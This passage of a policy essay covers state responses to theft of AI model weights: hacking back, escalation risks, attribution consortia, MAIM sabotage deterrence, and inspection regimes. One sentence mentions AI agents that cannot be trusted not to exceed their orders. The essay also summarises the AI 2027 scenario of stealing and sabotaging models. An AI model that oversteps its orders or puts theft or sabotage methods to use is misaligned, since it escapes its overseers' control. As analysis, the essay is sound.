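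The Trump administration came closer to the idea in March 2026, when the White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), this reopened the debate over companies "hacking back". But Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy does not explicitly call for a law to permit it. A strategy document cannot amend a criminal statute, so a developer that relied on it to attack a thief would still risk prosecution.

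The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* lists questions that have held the debate back for years, including who would vet the companies, who would approve their targets, which tools they could use, and who would be liable for mistakes.

A developer that sees its model weights being transferred can stop the transfer from its own side, without hacking back. Once the weights have arrived, a company's hackers are no more likely than a government's to find every copy. Both points weaken the best argument for hacking back, which is that a developer can act sooner because it may see the transfer as it happens, while a government agency needs hours or days to get involved.

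The risks are large in comparison. The thief may be using a server that belongs to a hospital that doesn't know it has been hacked. An amateur attack could destroy evidence or expose spyware the government had already planted there. A developer might also accept weak evidence against a competitor it would like to see harmed. And if the government directs a company's attack, international law may treat the attack as the government's own, so hiring companies would not necessarily protect the United States from the consequences.

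AI agents could do the hacking more cheaply, but after the July intrusion at Hugging Face it would be unwise to trust them not to exceed their orders. A developer can do more by giving the government its logs immediately. It can also ask a court for permission to seize the thief's American servers and web addresses, as Microsoft has done against several hacking groups.

### How a reply could spread

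If the United States retaliates against the wrong state, it commits an unlawful act against that state, which may take countermeasures. The rules meant to contain the first dispute would then permit a second, and each side might sincerely believe that the other had started it.

A government can also respond to a hack by means other than a cyber operation. According to the law firm Sidley, the 2026 strategy commits the US government not to confine its responses to "the 'cyber' realm". The International Law Commission doesn't require a countermeasure to resemble the original wrong. The United States can therefore answer a hack with trade measures, which it may prefer, but the other government can also use trade measures, such as restricting its mineral exports. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

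Cyberattacks on data centres are dangerous partly because the target may misread them. To find a stolen model, American hackers would have to get into the laboratory's network and look around. If the laboratory discovers them, it can't tell whether they came to watch, to delete one file, or to shut down the whole site. Ben Buchanan calls this the cybersecurity dilemma: an intrusion meant as defence looks like preparation for an attack. A government that considers its AI programme vital may assume the worst and respond before it loses the chance. (Some strategists would go further and make mutual sabotage a standing threat.)

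Retaliation is more likely to escalate if it causes physical damage. An operation that interrupts computing for a day is fairly easy to forgive, but one that disables the cooling and ruins the chips could count as a use of force. A commercial data centre may also run services for banks, clinics and foreign companies, and disrupting those services would give the foreign companies' governments complaints of their own.

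### Whether cyber operations have escalated

So far, states have mostly avoided escalation. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict between only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011, and most incidents were mild. Their data depend on public reports, so secret operations and secret replies are missing.

*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) gives several reasons why cyber operations rarely lead to escalation. A state may not have a suitable way into its opponent's systems when it wants to retaliate. Even if it does, the effects are uncertain and often limited, and using a cyber tool may reveal it to the opponent. Cyberattacks also rarely do enough damage to justify a military response.

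Jacquelyn Schneider found that players in war games held by the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 hesitated to launch cyberattacks for fear of escalation, but players who suffered such attacks rarely escalated in response. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional attack that did the same damage.

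Cyber operations can replace more destructive attacks. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump called off air strikes, and US forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. But cyber operations can still provoke retaliation. After Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges, Iranian hackers disrupted the websites of dozens of American banks. Many observers saw this as retaliation, although the banks had nothing to do with Stuxnet. AI developers and their suppliers would be obvious targets for a similar response.

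Disputes over stolen secrets have tended to escalate through courts and tariffs. *Case Study 4* (2021), part of a study of international norms by the Dutch think-tank HCSS, lists escalating "lawfare" (the use of legal action as a weapon) as a side effect of American indictments over Chinese economic espionage. It also concludes that the tariff war gave China less reason to hold back and made the theft look like a dispute between two countries instead of a breach of a wider norm. A penalty can therefore weaken the rule it is meant to enforce.

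This evidence is reassuring about a single, limited operation in response to a theft, but it is much weaker for a campaign to cripple another country's AI programme. Borghard and Lonergan's argument relies on cyber operations doing limited harm, and leaders may not see the loss of a frontier model, or of the machines that run it, as limited. War-game players and survey respondents also don't face the real fear of falling permanently behind.

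*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, depicts such a campaign. Chinese spies steal a 2.5-terabyte model from the leading American developer in under two hours by taking about 100 gigabytes from each of 25 servers. A monitoring program detects the unusual traffic, the developer tells the White House, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage the Chinese laboratory that has the model.

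By then, 40% of China's AI computing power is at a single, heavily protected site without outside connections. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose each of these steps, so the story is not evidence that a real theft would go this way, but it illustrates how failed retaliation could leave the thief with the model and bring both countries closer to war. The sabotage would also be hard to defend legally, because it would punish an act that the United States itself may not consider unlawful. Expelling diplomats would have been lawful under any interpretation and no less effective at recovering the model.

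## Who would run the regime, and whether rival states could join

In most cases so far, one government has made the rules, named the culprit and imposed the penalty. Allies could share these jobs, or an international body that includes rivals could take over some of them.

| | One state protecting its own developers | An alliance | A body that includes rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets security standards | Its legislature or regulator | Members together | Member states by treaty, advised by experts |
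| Who declares a culprit | Its leaders and intelligence agencies | Each member, using shared intelligence | Independent investigators |
| Who punishes | The same government | Each member under its own law | Member states, since the body has no force of its own |
| Who can object | Its own courts and legislature, within limits | Any member, by refusing to take part | Every member, including the accused |

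A single state can act fastest. Gekker and colleagues recommend a national strategy of this kind, because private laboratories face threats from foreign states that no company can handle alone. But the government that protects the victim also judges the accused, and it may be tempted to go further and take over AI development itself. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war from an American national project as high, along with the risks of losing control of the AI and of permanent authoritarian rule. They rate the risk of misuse as low, since one project can guard its models better. (Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development.)

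An alliance can cut off more of a thief's suppliers than the United States can alone, because a thief who loses American suppliers may still have Japanese or Dutch ones. Its members also need shared security standards. If a developer keeps copies of a model in five countries, each with a 2% chance of losing its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10%. If one careless country has a 20% chance instead, the total rises to 26%.

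Joint penalties take time. American prosecutors charged the hacker Zhang Shilong in December 2018 over thefts from more than 45 technology companies. The European Union sanctioned him 19 months later, in July 2020. It had no law for such sanctions until May 2019, and all its members had to agree. After 19 months, a stolen model would probably be obsolete. Still, a government that has to persuade its allies needs better evidence than one acting alone, which gives the accused some protection.

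A body that includes rival states would be the most credible but the least powerful. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a penalty. If an AI agency worked the same way, some of the states most able to steal a frontier model could veto their own punishment. The agency would realistically be limited to checking compliance with security standards and establishing facts.

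### Enforcing standards without treaties

Karnofsky doesn't think international standards require a treaty. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he calls it a common misconception that such standards are hopeless because treaties are so hard to agree. The United States has used soft power, threats and cyberwarfare to enforce its wishes on other countries without their permission, and he thinks it could do quite a lot of this if the stakes were high.

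The United States can certainly press foreign companies to comply with its sanctions. After leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, it threatened to penalise foreign firms that did business there. The French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project that August, even though the EU had forbidden European firms to comply with the American sanctions.

Governments are harder to influence. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept building more under heavy sanctions. China could respond by restricting mineral exports. The United States would also be enforcing a security standard abroad that it doesn't require at home, because no American law yet sets one for model weights. Other governments could reasonably suspect that the real purpose was to protect American companies.

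Karnofsky acknowledges that standards may slow careful developers and let careless ones overtake them. He hopes that careless developers will have trouble attracting talent and customers. This may be true of a start-up, but a state laboratory does not need customers and may be able to assign staff. Enforcement without treaties therefore seems feasible against companies and countries that depend on American banks and chips, but doubtful against the few states that matter most.

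### Safeguards on the power to accuse

A government that can punish foreign companies for theft can also use accusations of theft to help its own companies. In December 2018 President Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in the American case against Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, if it helped secure a trade deal with China. The case concerned sanctions on Iran, not theft, but the remark made it easy for China to present the charges as leverage in trade talks.

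One safeguard is to have someone else identify the thief. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), in *Stateless Attribution*, propose a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. They exclude governments, which often refuse to publish their evidence, make accusations for political purposes, and would steer investigators away from cases that might expose their own operations. (Microsoft sponsored the study, although its own proposal for such a body was less independent of states.) An investigation would go as follows:

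1. The victim asks for help and opens its networks. The consortium decides whether to take the case, perhaps by a minority vote, as four of the nine justices can do at the US Supreme Court.
2. Members analyse the evidence separately before comparing their results.
3. The parties concerned have a fixed period to respond before publication.
4. The consortium publishes its evidence and its degree of confidence, with a minority opinion if members disagree. It doesn't recommend a punishment.

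Davis and colleagues do not settle how the consortium would be funded, and they admit that it would lack the government intelligence that some cases require. Theft of weights by a careful state is probably one of those cases. Membership would also be a problem. Their examples of possible members include CrowdStrike and Huawei, but an American developer would be very unlikely to let Huawei's staff examine the logs of its weight servers, and a consortium without Chinese members would persuade few people in China. Only victims can ask for an investigation, so a laboratory wrongly accused of theft could not ask the consortium to clear its name. A body that judges AI thefts should accept requests from both the accuser and the accused.

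Publishing evidence can persuade bystanders even if the accused denies the charge. Davis and colleagues point to the Dutch-led investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the findings, but the published technical evidence led to a general consensus elsewhere that the findings were credible.

The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) proposes that international law require a government that publicly accuses another state of a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. She reports that the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted such standards. Stimson Center's *Whodunit in Cyberspace* notes that some security firms, scholars and think tanks have also called for transparency and standards of evidence. The drawback is that a government whose only proof comes from a spy would have to withhold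 the accusation or expose the source. The rule might therefore encourage governments to retaliate in secret, which outsiders can't check.

Companies also need a way to get off a penalty list. The committee that runs the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep an innocent company on it. The UN Security Council has a better procedure for its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. An independent ombudsperson reviews removal requests. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless the Council's sanctions committee unanimously agrees to keep it or a committee member has the matter referred to the full Council.

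To guard against accusations made for trade advantage, a regime could bar trade negotiators from voting on who is guilty, and require the developer that supplied the evidence to disclose which of the accused's products compete with its own. It could also forbid the government from lifting a penalty in exchange for lower tariffs, because a penalty that can be traded for concessions looks like a trade measure from the start. Presidents would dislike that rule because they would lose something to bargain with.

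### Deterrence by sabotage

Retaliation for theft is meant to discourage spying on AI developers, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that depends on such spying. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The only state to have it might quickly develop weapons that could overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust a promise to behave peacefully, so they would threaten to sabotage the state's project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

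The clearest warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Rivals could then escalate from covertly sabotaging a training run to openly attacking computers and finally destroying data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they needn't resort to bombing. They also want each side's readiness to use sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a war.

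MAIM differs from Karnofsky's retaliation provisions in that the sabotage comes before the harm, and the offence is building a system rather than stealing one. It also doesn't depend on attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur.

The regime depends on states seeing what their rivals are doing. Barnett and Scher argue that a state must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within its rival's "breakout time", the time the rival needs to advance secretly beyond the tolerated level. If spies need three months to notice a project and saboteurs need two more to disrupt it, they can stop a rival with a breakout time of eight months but not one with a breakout time of four.

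Letting rival states watch and sabotage AI developers conflicts with strict security. According to Barnett and Scher, developers under such a system must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but not so secure that rival states cannot watch and sabotage them. On RAND's scale, that is roughly SL3. A regime that pushed developers to SL5 and punished every intrusion would leave rivals unsure of each other's progress, and they might assume the worst. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

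### Whether spies can look without copying

One possible compromise is for states to tolerate spying on their AI projects but punish the copying of model weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats espionage as a milder step than covert sabotage, which is consistent with tolerating such spying.

The size of the files makes the line easier to enforce. At the limit of 32 kilobytes per second discussed earlier, a one-megabyte progress report takes about half a minute to leave the network, while a terabyte of weights takes a year. A developer could therefore make copying the weights nearly impossible without stopping all spying or guessing what an intruder intended.

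But a spy who can read training records today may find a way to the weights tomorrow, so the developer can't safely leave the spy in place. A weakness that lets in a foreign agency may also let in criminals. Research ideas don't fit the distinction between looking and copying, since anyone who has read about a better training method has effectively copied it. Preparation for sabotage is neither looking nor copying. To make a credible threat, a state may need to plant hidden software in its rival's network long before using it.

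Monitoring from outside would be safer. States could use satellites, track electricity consumption and chip deliveries, or agree to let each other's inspectors in. The Treaty on Open Skies allowed its members to make reconnaissance flights over one another's territory for a similar purpose. With these methods, a regime could punish every break-in and states would still have some information about each other's progress. That information would be poor, though. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing progress is harder than the proponents of MAIM acknowledge. A huge training run is fairly visible, but a state could also make a dangerous advance by giving an existing model a small amount of extra training, which satellites would not detect.

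### Criticisms of MAIM and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state, because giving up its programme would leave it about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If sabotage has a 60% chance of succeeding, a state that continues has a 40% chance of keeping its programme, while one that stops has none. One of the three adds, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

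Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres are large, hot and hard to hide, and that their suppliers are fragile. Even a state that carries on must spend money on protection, and it may choose less dangerous methods if rivals threaten only the most dangerous ones. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to slow a project, but in making it they partly give up the claim that MAIM can prevent one.

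Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Current law offers little support for the self-defence claim, since training a model isn't an armed attack.

Timing is another difficulty. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion might last only days or weeks, too short for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states can agree on earlier warning signs if the recursion turns out to be faster. They also think a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem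 reluctant to test the threshold. The analogy is imperfect because everyone can see when a power grid fails, while two governments might honestly disagree about whether a recursion had begun.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. This is probably their main disagreement, because states have much less reason to risk war over a rival's lead if they can catch up.

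*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that MAIM works only if the main states already believe in it, and there may always be someone who doesn't yet. Better chips and algorithms would also make it temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, but hope MAIM lasts until states have an arrangement they can verify. Sabotage may stop working sooner than they hope because, as Barnett and Scher note, each attack may use up a method while the other side improves its defences.

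Hendrycks and Khoja say many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That seems right for false alarms and sudden breakthroughs. But announcing plans for sabotage doesn't necessarily reduce the dangers, and a government that hears such plans may hide its project better.

### Why inspectors need the weights to stay put

A state that agrees to limit how it uses AI has to show that it is keeping its word. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that this depends on protecting the weights, because inspectors must be able to watch every running copy of a model to check how the state uses it. Inspectors can concentrate on one data centre if the weights can't leave it. But if someone has taken a copy elsewhere, they may find no violations at the data centre while someone uses the hidden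 copy in ways the agreement forbids. An agreement is easier to verify when fewer sites hold the weights and those sites are better guarded. Scher and Thiergart therefore think protection against theft is among the measures that must start early.

Inspectors could begin with simple methods, such as counting chips and installing cameras to check that they stay in place. They could also rerun a sample of the site's declared computing jobs in a separate data centre that both countries trusted not to leak. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside data, but could not efficiently join other groups to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart expect most of the technical methods to need years of research, but think physical access can often substitute for them.

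Physical access is risky because an inspector may be a spy. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. At an AI site, an inspector might learn valuable research ideas or how the guards work, even without access to the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using AI inspectors, since people may leak what they see. An AI system could examine the code and report only whether the site had complied. But each country would have to trust the inspection software, and would want to check it for hidden flaws first. An AI inspector would also need access to the computers the site is trying to isolate.

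Concentrating weights at a few sites makes them easier to sabotage, which suits MAIM. Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. A site secured against hackers could then still be exposed to missiles, so protecting weights wouldn't eliminate the threat of sabotage. But it would remove some of the milder options, while leaving more of those that could start a war.

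### What a ban on theft would offer each side

Rivals could also agree not to steal each other's weights, though promises about conduct in cyberspace have a poor record. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* observes that all UN members endorsed a set of norms in 2021, but that agreeing to norms has not been enough by itself. A ban on stealing weights would at least be specific, and it would close the loophole for military spying in the 2015 agreement.

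States could partly check such a ban with provenance tests. Each state would deposit secret fingerprints of its best models with a neutral body, and inspectors would compare the fingerprints with the weights at declared sites. Provenance tests would miss a copy that a thief ran in secret.

A ban on stealing weights would protect the leader more than the follower. Suppose the leader's weights are worth $10 billion to the follower, the follower's are worth $2 billion to the leader, and each side has a 25% chance of stealing the other's. Without a ban, the follower expects to gain $2.5 billion from stealing and to lose $500 million to theft, so it has no reason to sign unless it gets something else worth $2 billion.

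The trailing country might join in exchange for protection from sabotage, which it may fear more than theft. China's models are improving, so it has more to protect each year and a stronger reason to sign now than it would have had in 2023. Both sides would benefit if the agreement helped keep dangerous models from criminals and reckless third countries. The two governments could raise the subject in their existing talks on AI. The United States would have to give up stealing Chinese models and probably offer chips or access to its own models as well.

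Followers can also object that a ban is unfair, because countries that now defend their industrial secrets once copied other people's. Samuel Slater broke British law in 1789 by leaving England after memorizing how its textile machinery worked, and he then helped found the American cotton industry. A ban on stealing frontier models would make it harder for followers to catch up just as the models become most valuable. This objection is stronger for models used mainly to run businesses than for models that could help someone make a virus, because every country is safer if fewer people have the dangerous ones. A ban limited to dangerous models would be easier to justify, although the leader would probably want it to cover all models.

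Some developers, including several in China, publish their weights. They have little to lose from theft, so a ban on it gives them almost nothing, and they can say they already share what the leader keeps for itself. But a thief could retrain a stolen model slightly and publish it as its own, and a state could lawfully release a model as dangerous as the ones that others guard. Barnett and Scher expect open release of highly capable models to increase the risk of misuse drastically, and *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses a red line for open weights. A workable agreement would probably need a single capability threshold, below which anyone may publish weights and above which everyone must guard them.

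Followers would then ask what they get for leaving the most capable models to others. The leader could offer to run its models for them while keeping the weights at home. But it could also cut off that access, as happened to foreign users of Fable and Mythos in June 2026, so a country may still want its own copy of the weights.
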